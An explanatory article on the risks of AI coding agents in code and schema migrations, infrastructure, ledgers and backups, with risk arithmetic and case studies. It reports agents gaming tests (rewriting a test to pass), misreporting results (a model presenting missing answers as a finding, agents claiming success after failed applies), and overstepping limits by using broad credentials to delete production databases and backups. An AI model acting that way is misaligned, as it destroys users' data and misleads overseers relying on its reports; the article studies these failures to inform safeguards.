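# Risk aversion and the use of AI coding agents on migrations, infrastructure, financial ledgers and backups

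## What coding agents do, and the four kinds of work in question

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and works through a software task over many steps. Earlier coding assistants suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed. With an agent, the programmer describes a result in plain language and can leave the agent to read the existing code, edit it, run the tests, read the error messages and edit again. Well-known agents include Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Devin. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code can also control a browser where the user is already logged in, connect to outside services under the user's identity, schedule its own later work and delegate to up to a thousand copies of itself in one run.

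Agents now draft a large part of new software. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports figures from *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's annual report on activity on its site. Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the changes proposed on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March. GitHub counted only the agents it could detect, so the true share is probably higher, and it counted proposed changes, not lines of code. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code by April, with engineers' approval, according to *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026).

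How well agents do the work is less clear. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, graded six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, satisfied 65% of the grading checklist on average. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, including coding, than at tasks that call for judgment. In the same round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models under test.

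Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) is closer to ordinary company software. Its ten tasks come from private production code and cover subjects including billing, tax and moving customers. The best of eight set-ups, Claude Code running Fable 5.1, resolved 38.8%. Ten tasks is a small sample, and a stronger model has come out since that September release. But on either test somebody still has to check the output, and most of what follows depends on who or what does the checking, and when.

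### From request to production

Suppose a company wants to replace an old library, ready-made code that other programs call, for handling dates. A developer describes the job to an agent. The agent works on a branch, a separate copy of the code where its edits don't affect anyone else, and replaces the old library in the several hundred places that call it. Then it opens a pull request, a proposed change that others check before adding it to the shared code. Meta calls this a diff.

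Next, automated checks (builds, tests and rules) run on every pull request without a person. A build turns the source code into a working program, and a test runs part of that program and compares the result with the expected one. These checks are fast and cost little to run, but an agent can edit the tests along with the code. An engineer writing as 3h4x (2026) gives the example of an agent that cannot repair a function for reading an account balance, so it rewrites the test to set a number to 42 and confirm that the number is 42. The test then passes even though the function is still broken. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for developers, treats this as a standard hazard and calls for human review of every test that an agent changes.

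After the checks, another engineer traditionally reviews the change and approves it, sends it back or rejects it. Many teams now have automated reviewers examine the change first. *AI coding guardrails are mostly the old guardrails* describes the process at Photoroom, a photo-editing company, where one review looks at the agent's plan before any coding starts and specialised reviewers later examine security, database queries, tests and so on in parallel. Human attention still limits how quickly changes can be reviewed. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that agents raised coding productivity, but reviews took longer, drew more comments and led to revisions more often, so part of the gain never reached finished software. This bottleneck is a large part of why some companies, including Intercom and Meta, have begun to let certain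 changes through without a human reviewer.

Merging a pull request means accepting it into the shared code, which Meta calls "landing" it. Deployment then puts the new version into production, the live system that customers use, rather than the test or staging copies where engineers try things out. Many faults appear only at this stage. In *Why are good developers so wary of agentic development?*, Laycock (2026) attributes good developers' caution to this gap between software that has been built and software that works in production. Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, had expected good developers to be early adopters of agentic development.

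If the date change causes problems in production, the company can use a revert, which undoes the merged change in the code, or a rollback, which restores the previous running version. Both are quick, but neither repairs the damage the faulty version has already done, such as misdated invoices or deleted records.

### Proposing a change and acting on a live system

In the workflow described so far, the agent only proposes changes, which must pass checks and review and be merged before they affect live systems. An organisation can also trust an agent much further by giving it credentials (the passwords, keys and access tokens that let a program act on live systems). The agent's commands then take effect as soon as it runs them.

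Terraform, a common tool for managing cloud systems, separates describing changes from making them. Engineers write files that describe the servers, networks and databases they want, a practice called infrastructure as code. The "plan" command lists what would have to change to match the files, and "apply" makes the changes. The engineer 3h4x lets agents write the files but never run "apply", because the command can stop halfway, after a timeout for instance, and leave the cloud half-changed. The agent may still report success, and people then discover the problem hours later. 3h4x also keeps a human involved in every database migration.

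Telling an agent to stay away from production does not prevent it from reaching production. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* ranks controls by what enforces them. An instruction in a project file is only a preference. A permission rule is a real control, and a sandbox, which confines the agent to a closed-off part of the machine, is a boundary that the operating system maintains. OWASP observes that many developers run agents with automatic acceptance switched on, which lets the agent work with all the permissions of the developer who started it. Even if the agent was only asked to draft a pull request, its blast radius (how much of the system, and how many people, one mistake can harm) is that of the developer's account.

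Scott's *Trust Engineering as a New Discipline for Builders* describes a 2026 incident at PocketOS, a software company. A Cursor agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. The agent found an access token with broad powers and made a single call to the cloud provider, which deleted the production database and the backups on the same volume in nine seconds.

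Most of the worst accidents on public record follow this pattern. The newsletter The AI Corner lists PocketOS alongside the online school DataTalks.Club, which lost its whole cloud environment and two and a half years of student data in a Terraform session that an agent was running. The Stack's *You can restart an AI agent* recounts the earlier case of the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, whose Replit agent wiped a live database in July 2025 during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Such a list can't show how often these accidents happen, because a deleted database is more likely to make news than a dull bug in a reviewed change. It also includes an exception, a set of regressions at Anthropic in the spring of 2026 that got past human reviewers, automated reviewers and several layers of tests. Still, the pattern is what one would expect, because a command run with live credentials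 takes effect before anyone can catch an error in it.

For this reason, careful organisations tend to give agents some parts of a job and not others. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an operator who had agents write the code and do much of the technical review. She decided herself what entered production, and she gave the agents no access to production data. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, similarly lets an agent propose a financial transaction but has a separate controller execute it.

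Gold (2026) disagrees in *I trust my coding agents with production secrets now*. An engineer with decades of experience in infrastructure and security, Gold gives agents direct access to server keys and an email password. The secrets are stored in a vault, and the agents generally use them without seeing their values. This is a good defence against a leaked key but does less against a mistaken command, since an agent can use a key to delete things even if it can't read the key.

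### The four kinds of work

*Migration* has two very different meanings. A code migration moves existing code to a new tool, library, language or build system without changing what the code does; the date library is one example. Because the program should behave as it did before, the existing tests can usually show whether the migration worked. The post *Revised rules of engineering leadership*, by Will Larson of the credit-card company Imprint, gives examples of how quick this work has become. One engineer took a few weeks to add static types, labels that let a machine check how code uses its data, to all of the company's frontend code. Another spent a few hours a day for a few days replacing the tool that installs outside packages.

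A schema migration changes the structure of a live database, and sometimes the data in it. If a migration removes a column of old phone numbers, reverting the commit restores the code that reads the column, but not the phone numbers. The distinction between proposing a change and making it is also less clear for schema migrations, because many teams store them as scripts that run automatically at deployment, so whoever approves the pull request also approves the deletion.

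*Infrastructure* similarly has two meanings. It can mean build files, which tell machines how to compile, test and package code. A mistake there usually breaks the build, and the team sees it within minutes. It can also mean the live servers, networks and databases in the cloud that customers depend on. Infrastructure as code involves both, because an edit to a Terraform file changes live resources only when it is applied. But OWASP lists build files among the changes that need the closest review, because they run automatically, with elevated privileges, in places that other systems trust. A bad line in a deployment workflow can expose the company's secrets without breaking anything visible.

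A *ledger* is the record of money owed and moved. Accountants normally use double entry, recording every transaction at least twice, as a debit to one account and a credit to another, and the totals must agree. When a customer pays a £50 bill, cash goes up by £50 and the amount the customer owes goes down by £50. The totals will disagree if a program records only one side, but they will still agree if it records £500 on both. Catching the second error requires reconciliation, which means comparing the ledger with an independent record such as a bank statement. Work on a ledger ranges from laying out a monthly report to writing the code that posts entries, so this category also includes both low-risk and dangerous work.

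A *backup* is a copy of data from which an organisation can rebuild after a loss. The work includes scheduling copies, setting rules for deleting old ones and managing permissions on the place where they are stored. A backup job can fail for months without any customer noticing. Engineers can detect the failure with a restore test, in which they rebuild the data from the backup. Backups also affect how much harm mistakes elsewhere do. Deleting a database may cause only a brief disruption if a good copy exists somewhere the agent could not reach, but Snowflake's *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026) warns that one mistake can now destroy the database and its backups together.

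### The rule of thumb

A common rule of thumb divides this work by subject, allowing agents to work on migrations and infrastructure but not ledgers and backups. Some practitioners' views roughly fit this division. In a post, Larson argues enthusiastically for using agents on migrations. One organisation interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) gives agents wide authority to analyse and modernise old systems, while people keep firm control of high-stakes architectural decisions. Workday (2026) warns that a single mistake in payroll or the company ledger can mean a missed paycheck or a regulator's fine. Workday was announcing guardrail products at the time, but these harms are real.

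The infrastructure part has much weaker support. In *Removing humans from the loop has become a status symbol*, written for the billing-software company Lago, Sarkissian (2026) argues that we need to decide where an agent should stop. He lists infrastructure and billing as work that changes things other people rely on. 3h4x, who uses agents on infrastructure every day, would let them write all the infrastructure code but not run any of it.

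The rule therefore relies on the subject of a change to predict how much damage it could do, which works only if dangerous changes are concentrated in work on ledgers and backups. The accidents at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club are evidence against that assumption, since both began in work that the rule permits. A scarcity of ledger accidents would be only weak evidence for it, because an organisation that follows the rule gives its agents few chances to damage a ledger.

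## What rare mistakes cost across thousands of changes

The total damage from any kind of work depends on how often a change goes wrong, how many changes an organisation makes and how much harm each failure does. Coding agents raise the number of changes, so a failure rate that nobody would notice in one engineer's output can matter a great deal. In early 2026, the payments company Stripe was merging more than 1,300 pull requests a week that its own agents had written entirely and people had reviewed, according to Stripe's *Minions*.

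Let p be the probability that a merged change does harm, and n the number of changes. Suppose for now that failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make another more or less likely. A single change is harmless with probability 1 − p, and all n are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

The expected number of failures, the average over many such periods, is np. If each failure costs L, the expected loss is npL.

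The table applies the formula to 1,300 changes a week, or 67,600 a year. The failure rates are illustrations, not measurements of Stripe's agents.

| Chance that one change does harm | Expected failures a week | Chance of at least one in a week | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 | 73% | practically certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.13 | 12% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.013 | 1.3% | 49% |
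| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0013 | 0.13% | 6.5% |

At a rate of one failure per 100,000 changes, a team would have no failures in about half of all years, and at most one in most years. But if a failure means losing the customer database, a 49% chance of it every year is intolerable. To keep the yearly chance below 5%, the company would need a rate of about one in 1.3 million, which is far too low to confirm by watching a few months of changes.

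The frequency of failures is a poor guide to their cost. Suppose one in 1,000 changes to a website's layout causes a fault that costs $500 to fix. At 67,600 changes a year, the expected loss is about $34,000. If one in 100,000 changes to another system causes a $5 million loss, the expected loss over the same number of changes is about $3.4 million, which is a hundred times higher even though failures are a hundred times rarer.

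### One mistake, repeated

The formula holds only if mistakes are independent, and agents' mistakes are not. A company may run one model with one set of instructions on hundreds of similar changes. If the model gets the old date library's handling of time zones wrong, it can make the same error everywhere it replaces that library.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 1,300 weekly changes come in 13 batches of 100, and that each batch has a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong throughout. The expected number of failures is still 1.3 a week. But the chance of a week with any failure falls from 73% to 1.3%, and any such week has at least 100 failures. If failures were independent, a week with ten or more would happen about once in a million weeks. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the weekly count varies, rises from about 1.1 to 11.4.

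If losses simply add up, the expected loss is the same whether faults come separately or in batches, but batches make the worst week worse. In practice, losses may not add up this way. A hundred copies of one fault can take less work to repair than a hundred different faults, because engineers need to diagnose only one. They can also do more damage if they take down every service at once and leave nothing running to fall back on. Batches also make a team's record misleading, because the team can go months without a failure and still face the same average risk.

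Real agents fall somewhere between independence and this extreme. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 50 real bugs from open-source Python projects and ran each model five times on every bug. For almost every task, either all five runs fixed the bug or none did. GPT-5 submitted a patch every time, but on 19 of the 50 tasks all five patches failed the tests. Its wrong patches for a given bug were also much more alike than patches for unrelated bugs. That comparison is weak evidence because any two attempts at one bug will probably touch the same code, and the all-or-nothing pattern may partly mean that some bugs are harder. Whatever the cause, running the agent again or checking that its answers agree would not have exposed most of these errors. Asking GPT-5 to explain its reading of the bug before editing raised its success rate only from 44.4% to 46.0%.

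Newer models have since overtaken all four, and repeated attempts at one bug are not quite the same as similar edits across a codebase. Still, models from different companies also make some of the same errors. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) collected 199,840 code samples from five models and checked them for references to nonexistent software packages. Each model invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages it mentioned, and 104 of the invented names appeared in all five models' output.

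Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and recorded which tests each program failed. About two thirds of the pairs of programs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict, and this rose to 72% on edge cases such as the largest permitted input. In a simulation, voting among five programs raised reliability only from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, the share of the possible improvement was 24%.

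It is unclear whether better models will make more varied mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found that, on coding problems, the stronger models they tested had more distinctive failures. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the opposite on multiple-choice questions, where more accurate models were more likely to agree on a wrong answer. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. The coding result is more relevant here, but it comes from contest problems and mostly small or older models.

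People share blind spots too, though perhaps to a lesser degree than models. Nogueira and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written by separate human teams to the same specification often failed on the same inputs. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a study of test generation in which the errors of model-written checkers clustered tightly, while human errors were widely spread. A company's hundred agents may also all run on one model, without the variety of habits found among a hundred engineers.

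### What risk aversion adds

A risk-neutral decision-maker cares only about expected loss, while a risk-averse one prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Economists represent risk aversion with a concave utility function, in which each extra dollar adds less value than the one before, so losing a million dollars does more harm than gaining a million does good. A common choice is the logarithm of wealth, which makes losing half its wealth equally bad for a rich firm and a poor one, but losing a fixed sum much worse for the poor one.

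If agents save a firm $300,000 a year but bring a 1% yearly chance of a $20 million loss, the expected loss is $200,000 a year and the expected net gain is $100,000. A risk-neutral firm would therefore use them.

Now give the firm logarithmic utility and total wealth of $21 million. In a good year it ends with $21.3 million and in a bad year with $1.3 million. Its expected change in utility is

0.99 × ln(21.3/21) + 0.01 × ln(1.3/21) ≈ 0.0140 − 0.0278 = −0.0138

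The result is negative, so the firm declines. For this firm the bet is as bad as a certain loss of about $287,000. For a firm worth $2 billion the same calculation gives

0.99 × ln(2000.3/2000) + 0.01 × ln(1980.3/2000) ≈ 0.0001485 − 0.0000990 = +0.0000495

This firm accepts, and the bet is worth about $99,000 to it, almost the full expected value. A firm with wealth of about $34 million would be indifferent. Two firms that agree on every fact about an agent can therefore both be right to make opposite decisions, which is one reason to be wary of copying another company's rule.

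The larger firm has to be careful about accepting the same terms on a hundred components, though. If the failures are independent, it can expect about one $20 million loss a year against $30 million in savings, which it can easily afford. But if a shared fault would make all of them fail together, the firm has a 1% chance each year of losing $2 billion. The expected value is the same, but with logarithmic utility the firm should decline.

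Logarithmic utility is only a convenient assumption. Shareholders who own pieces of many companies may want each company to be close to risk-neutral. But a calculation based on a firm's wealth includes only the harm to the firm. A payroll error could also leave customers' employees without rent money, and the firm's large balance sheet would not justify taking that risk.

The same arithmetic can help a firm choose between safeguards. Suppose the $21 million firm can make the accident either ten times rarer or ten times smaller, for instance by keeping a copy of the data where the agents can't reach it. Either measure cuts the expected loss from $200,000 to $20,000 and raises the expected value of the bet to $280,000. But the bet is worth about $241,000 to the firm if the accident is rarer (a 0.1% chance of losing $20 million) and about $279,000 if it is smaller (a 1% chance of losing $2 million).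 A risk-averse firm should therefore pay more to limit the damage than to make the same damage rarer. A limit is also usually easier to verify. An engineer can check today which databases an agent's credentials open, while an accident rate of 0.1% a year takes a very long time to observe.

### When caution pays and when it doesn't

A loss justifies caution if it could ruin the firm or if nobody can reverse it. The economic argument about irreversible choices goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), which considers whether to develop a wilderness when its future value is uncertain. A developer can build on preserved land later, but can't restore the wilderness after building. If people will learn more about its value in the meantime, preserving it for now has an extra benefit, because they can still use what they learn. Economists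 call this quasi-option value, and even a risk-neutral owner should take it into account.

The same reasoning applies to deleting data. Suppose an agent proposes to delete an old table of records, which would save $20,000 in storage over the coming years. There is a 5% chance that the company will need the records, in which case having deleted them would cost it $300,000. Deleting the table now has a positive expected value of $20,000 − 0.05 × $300,000 = $5,000. But if an audit next quarter will settle whether anyone needs the records, the company can wait and delete them only if nobody does. Waiting uses up $1,000 of the saving, so its expected value is 0.95 × $19,000 = $18,050.

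Waiting is worth more here only because the audit will produce an answer. A company that bars agents from its ledger for two years without measuring anything can't justify the delay on these grounds, because it learns nothing about how they would have done. Engineers can also learn how an agent behaves by trying it on changes they can undo before anyone relies on it for irreversible ones.

Risk aversion gives little reason for extra caution about small, reversible losses. For the $21 million firm, a 1% chance of losing $2,000 has an expected cost of $20, and risk aversion adds about a tenth of a cent. A manager can't use risk to justify requiring two approvals for every such change, because the engineers' time costs more than the accidents. But if a small loss can happen in hundreds of places at once, the manager should treat it as one large loss.

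People are also too cautious when they compare agents with perfection instead of with the engineers who would otherwise do the work. If engineers cause a failure in one of every 1,000 changes and agents in one of every 800, agents making 1,300 changes a week would cause about 1.6 failures a week. Engineers would have caused 1.3, so the switch adds only about one failure every three weeks, and the labour saved has to outweigh only those extra failures. If agents fail less often than engineers, keeping the work with engineers leads to more failures, although the shared errors described above may still make the agents' worst week worse.

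Google has long set a numerical limit on acceptable failure, called an error budget. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of the company's book on site reliability engineering (the practice of keeping large services running), explains how it works. The product's managers set a target, for example that the service should answer 99.999% of queries successfully in a quarter. The remaining 0.001% is the budget. A fault that makes 0.0002% of the quarter's queries fail uses a fifth of it. Developers can release new versions as long as some budget remains. If failures use it up, and the reliability team has the authority to stop launches, releases pause while engineers work on testing and reliability.

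Google treats its availability target as both a minimum and a maximum, because reliability that users can't notice costs money and slows development. In the chapter's example, a service has $1 million in revenue, and raising its availability from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth 0.09% of that, or $900. The improvement isn't worth making if it costs more than $900. A company could apply the same approach to review by counting failures against one error budget, whether a person or an agent wrote the change, and tightening the checks when the budget runs low.

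A budget of failed requests suits failures that end when the service recovers. It is less suitable where one failure can be far worse than another. Google gives the example of an application that stores contacts, where missing profile pictures are a nuisance that engineers would fix quickly. If the application shows one user's private contacts to another, Google would consider it right to take the whole service down, however few requests are involved. A duplicated payment or a deleted archive is closer to the leaked contacts, because it can do serious harm while adding very little to the number of failed requests.

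### Four questions to ask of any component

Most organisations don't know p or L precisely for a particular component, but they can usually answer four simpler questions that together give a rough idea of both.

The cost of many faults grows until somebody finds them. If a change misprices 40 invoices a day and each costs $25 to correct, the company loses $1,000 if it notices the same day and $30,000 if it notices after a month. The agent may also repeat the mistake in the meantime. If it makes 1,300 changes a week and the fault stays hidden for four weeks, it will make another 5,200 changes, any of which may contain the same fault.

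**Can people undo the damage?** Reverting a change restores only the code. Staff can repair some damage, such as wrong refunds, but this takes a known amount of time and some apologies, and L should include both.

An organisation can directly control how far the mistakes an agent makes while working can reach. Stripe runs each agent on a disposable machine in a test environment, without real user data, access to production services or unrestricted use of the network. Because a mistake there can damage only that machine, Stripe lets its agents run commands with full permissions and without asking for confirmation. The reach of the finished code has to be considered separately, because the isolation covers only what an agent does while it works. Once Stripe merges and deploys the code, a bug in it can reach as many customers as a bug in anyone else's code, and protection then depends on human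 reviewers and the company's three million tests.

**Does an independent check exist?** A check is worth most when it fails on different cases from the work it examines. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If two checkers wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept it with probability

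p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checkers miss 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are uncorrelated, both miss 0.5%. In the worst case, the weaker checker misses every false claim that the better one misses, so both miss 5%. Gorbett and colleagues measured correlations by reading the internal activity of pairs of models as they judged the same claims. The correlation averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At those values, the two checkers in the example would both miss about 2.9% of false claims if they came from the same family and 2.2% if they came from different families. Using a second family helps a little, but the rate is still more than four times what it would be with uncorrelated errors. In the experiments, mixing families made no consistent difference to how often both models accepted a false claim, because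 the accuracy of each model mattered more.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and estimated that the panel provided about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The items were ambiguous enough for people to disagree about them, so the numbers won't carry over to code review, but a company that counts nine models' approvals as nine independent checks would also be overestimating how much they add.

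Evidence from software also favours separating the check from the work. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) asked models to write tests for programs that contained faults. The tests caught about 14% of the faults when a model wrote them after producing the faulty code, and 25% when it wrote them from the task description before any code existed. The researchers chose faults that were hard to detect, so the gap is more informative than either figure. It suggests that having the tests written from the specification first is an easy precaution.

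Having a different model do one of the reviews can also help. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and documentation that one model had written. Two fresh reviews by that same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by another model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A weaker outside model added nothing over the original model.

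Agents also look for different things from people. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had ten models search 20 software projects for bugs and compared the results with 2,457 bugs that maintainers later fixed. The best set-up found 20.8% of those fixed bugs. Most of the agents' other findings were also real bugs, but not ones the maintainers had fixed. Agents reported more errors in arithmetic and comparisons, while maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle some kind of input. Repeated searches by one model overlapped with each other far more than with the maintainers' fixes. An agent is therefore useful alongside a human reviewer, but running the same agent again is a poor substitute for that reviewer.

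The most independent checks don't rely on anyone's reading of the code. Examples include reconciliation, restore tests, and comparing a program's outputs before and after a change. If such a check exists and the agent can't edit it, the agent's reliability matters much less.

Averaging the four answers would be a mistake. People notice a missing production database within minutes, but that doesn't bring back the data. An irreversible change with a wide reach needs a strong check before it takes effect, whatever the other answers are. If people can undo a change completely and it reaches only a few users, a slower or weaker check may be enough.

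The rule of thumb forbids agents to work on ledgers but allows them to work on infrastructure, so it can block low-risk changes and permit high-risk ones. Suppose an agent with read-only access to the ledger changes the layout of a monthly report drawn from it. An accountant will see a misplaced column the next time she opens the report, and she can compare the totals with the ledger itself. Only the finance team uses the report, and a revert restores the old layout. Now suppose an agent edits a Terraform file in a way that makes the tool replace a production database instead of resizing it. Every customer depends on that database, and the only check is a person reading one line in a long plan. The error shows only after the old database is gone, and the data may be unrecoverable.

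## Handing over code and build migrations

Most code migrations do well on these four questions. The old version shows what the new one should do, so engineers have an independent standard to check against. They can throw away a bad pull request before merging it, and reverting a merged one usually undoes the whole change, unlike reverting a schema migration. The work is also one small job repeated hundreds or thousands of times, so careful instructions and checks are worth the effort.

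### Google's early results

Google stored many identifiers, such as those for customers and advertising campaigns, as 32-bit integers, which can't go above 2,147,483,647. As the available numbers ran out, engineers had to widen the identifiers to 64 bits everywhere the code used them. They spent about two years migrating one identifier by hand. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how three developers then migrated 39 identifiers in twelve months with the help of a language model.

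The work took 595 changes. The model wrote 74.45% of them. Developers then edited about half of those and wrote the remaining quarter themselves. The developers estimated that the tool halved the total time, but nobody timed the work or ran a comparison without the model, and the developers had helped shape the tool.

Before anyone saw a change, the tool ran six checks, starting with those that needed the least computation. It discarded a file if the model had returned nothing usable, had changed only the spacing, or had left code that no longer parsed. It then asked the model whether the change was necessary, and discarded the file if the answer was no. Finally, it ran the build and the tests. Only the fourth check relied on the model's judgment, and a change the model wrongly approved still had to pass the build and the tests.

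The existing tests could show that nothing had broken, but not that the migration had worked, because a test that uses customer number 5 passes whether the code allows 32 bits or 64. Google therefore told the model to put numbers above the 32-bit limit into the tests. The model was then editing the tests used to check its own work, so people still had to read them.

The code's owners released changes slowly and watched for trouble in the two of the 39 migrations that could affect several teams at once. Reverting a migration like this becomes less useful with time, because the old code can't hold a number above the old limit once the system has issued one.

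*How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) covers several other projects. In one, the model moved 5,359 test files to a newer version of a testing library in three months, and about 87% of the code it wrote was committed unchanged. Engineers couldn't review the changes as fast as the model produced them, so the team limited how many it generated each week. In the identifier project, people usually had to undo at least some of the model's edits. Google used an older Gemini model. Current models would probably need less correction, but that alone wouldn't give the reviewers more time.

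### Bloomberg's two campaigns

Bloomberg, the financial-data company, had thousands of repositories (separate codebases, each with an owning team) on old build and packaging tools that still worked. Upgrading any one of them was worthwhile but never urgent. Corchero, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg*, report what happened when a central team generated the upgrades automatically. Its pipeline had five stages, and only the third and fifth began with a call to a model:

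1. Ordinary code sorts the repository into a type and collects facts about it.
2. Ordinary code turns those facts into a prompt, using a template for that type. The same facts always give the same prompt.
3. The model carries out the migration.
4. Ordinary code checks the result against rules that the team wrote after earlier failures. If a check fails, the pipeline sends the errors back to the model, up to three times.
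5. The model writes the description that the owning team will read, including any warnings that remain.

The team had once let a model do the sorting as well, but the same package could land in different types on different runs.

One campaign moved C++ projects from an in-house build system to the widely used CMake. The old build files followed a regular format, so the model only had to extract each file's contents into a structured list. The pipeline then generated the new build file from templates. A mistake in a template affected many repositories, but the team could fix it for all of them at once. The pipeline built each project and ran its unit tests before opening a pull request. One group of 1,877 projects was so standardised that a conventional program could convert them without a model.

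The other campaign changed how Python programs were packaged. These programs fell into 18 categories, many with one-off cases, and the model had to write the migration itself. Its hardest job was listing the packages each program needed, because a package and its modules can have different names. For example, the module PIL comes from a package called pillow. If the model chose the wrong package, the program could still build and fail only when somebody used it. The team therefore gave the model production records of the modules each program had loaded. The pipeline also compared each program's help text before and after the migration, which checked that the program started but not that it could do its job.

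The study covers pull requests opened by the end of April 2026 and their outcomes two months later. The last row below is calculated from the others.

| | C++ builds | Python packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate repositories | about 6,700 | about 1,900 |
| Pull requests | 2,039 | 294 |
| Merged | 698 (34.2%) | 31 (10.5%) |
| Rejected | 165 (8.1%) | 64 (21.8%) |
| No decision | 1,176 (57.7%) | 199 (67.7%) |
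| Merged, as a share of those decided | 81% | 33% |

Corchero and colleagues attribute much of the gap to how late in the process errors could be caught. In the C++ campaign, compiling and testing caught most errors inside the pipeline, and the owner received a build file that already worked. In the Python campaign, the only complete check was for the owner to deploy the program and use it. The owner therefore took on the risk and had good reason to reject or delay the change. One Python developer told the team that a generated change had been very useful but had broken some unit tests, and that the bot should have run them first.

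This explanation is plausible, but the study can't separate it from other possible causes. The C++ projects were more alike, that campaign started earlier, and a part-time engineer helped owners with their reviews. The team also changed models, prompts and checks along the way, ran no controlled comparison, and evaluated a system it had built itself. With more than half of the pull requests undecided, the 81% and 33% figures could change considerably. A merge shows only that an owner accepted a change, which is weaker evidence than months of trouble-free use.

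As models improved, Corchero and colleagues let them write more of the changes and retired some of the code that had compensated for the models' weaknesses. They made it a rule not to expand the models' role in verifying changes, because an error that slipped through could harm hundreds of repositories. The evidence on shared errors supports this rule, since a model that misreads a build file may well approve a change based on the same misreading.

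### The burden on the receiving teams

Most of Bloomberg's pull requests went unanswered. The central team estimated that a C++ migration took about two person-days by hand, so the 698 merged ones may have saved around 1,400 person-days. But each owner still had to review, test and deploy a change that nobody had asked for, with no deadline and little immediate benefit. If this work took two hours per pull request, the 1,375 undecided ones across both campaigns would need 2,750 hours of other teams' time, or about 344 working days. Generating more pull requests would only have lengthened the queue. Owners were still merging C++ changes at a steady pace two months after the last one arrived.

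Rejected changes were sometimes still useful. Owners rejected Python changes in 51 repositories, but they later completed the migration themselves in 34 of these, and in 14 of those 34 they reused most of the generated code. A common reason for starting again was that developers couldn't add their own edits to the bot's branch, which is easy to fix and unrelated to the quality of the model.

Corchero and colleagues suggest that companies with one shared codebase, such as Google, don't face the problem in the same form, because one change can update all the affected code together. Google's reviewers still couldn't keep up, so a shared codebase doesn't remove the burden of review. Spotify's figures can't be compared with Bloomberg's rates because they leave out the pull requests that nobody merged. InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026) reports that Spotify's migration agent produces 1,000 merged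 pull requests every ten days, and according to Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*, a recent Java migration across its backend services took three days.

### Comparing a program with its translation

Translating a program into another language changes every line, which makes the new code hard to review by reading. Engineers can instead run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. Ladybird's developers did this in early 2026 with part of the open-source web browser's JavaScript engine, the part that turns the scripts on a web page into bytecode, simple instructions for the browser to carry out.

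Kling (2026), in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, describes using Claude Code and Codex to translate C++ code from Ladybird into about 25,000 lines of Rust. Kling directed the agents through hundreds of small prompts and finished in about two weeks, compared with an estimated several months by hand. The new version had to produce bytecode identical to the old version's. Two test suites with 65,359 tests between them showed no regressions. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running, comparing their output for every script.

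The team could also return to the C++ version after merging the Rust one. According to Ladybird (2026), the Rust version became the default in February, but one setting restored the C++ version and another ran both to compare them. In March, the team deleted the C++ version, which removed both options. While the two versions had to match exactly, the new code had to copy the old code's inefficiencies. Once the team no longer needed the match, it replaced a routine that had been taking about 800 milliseconds while one popular site loaded.

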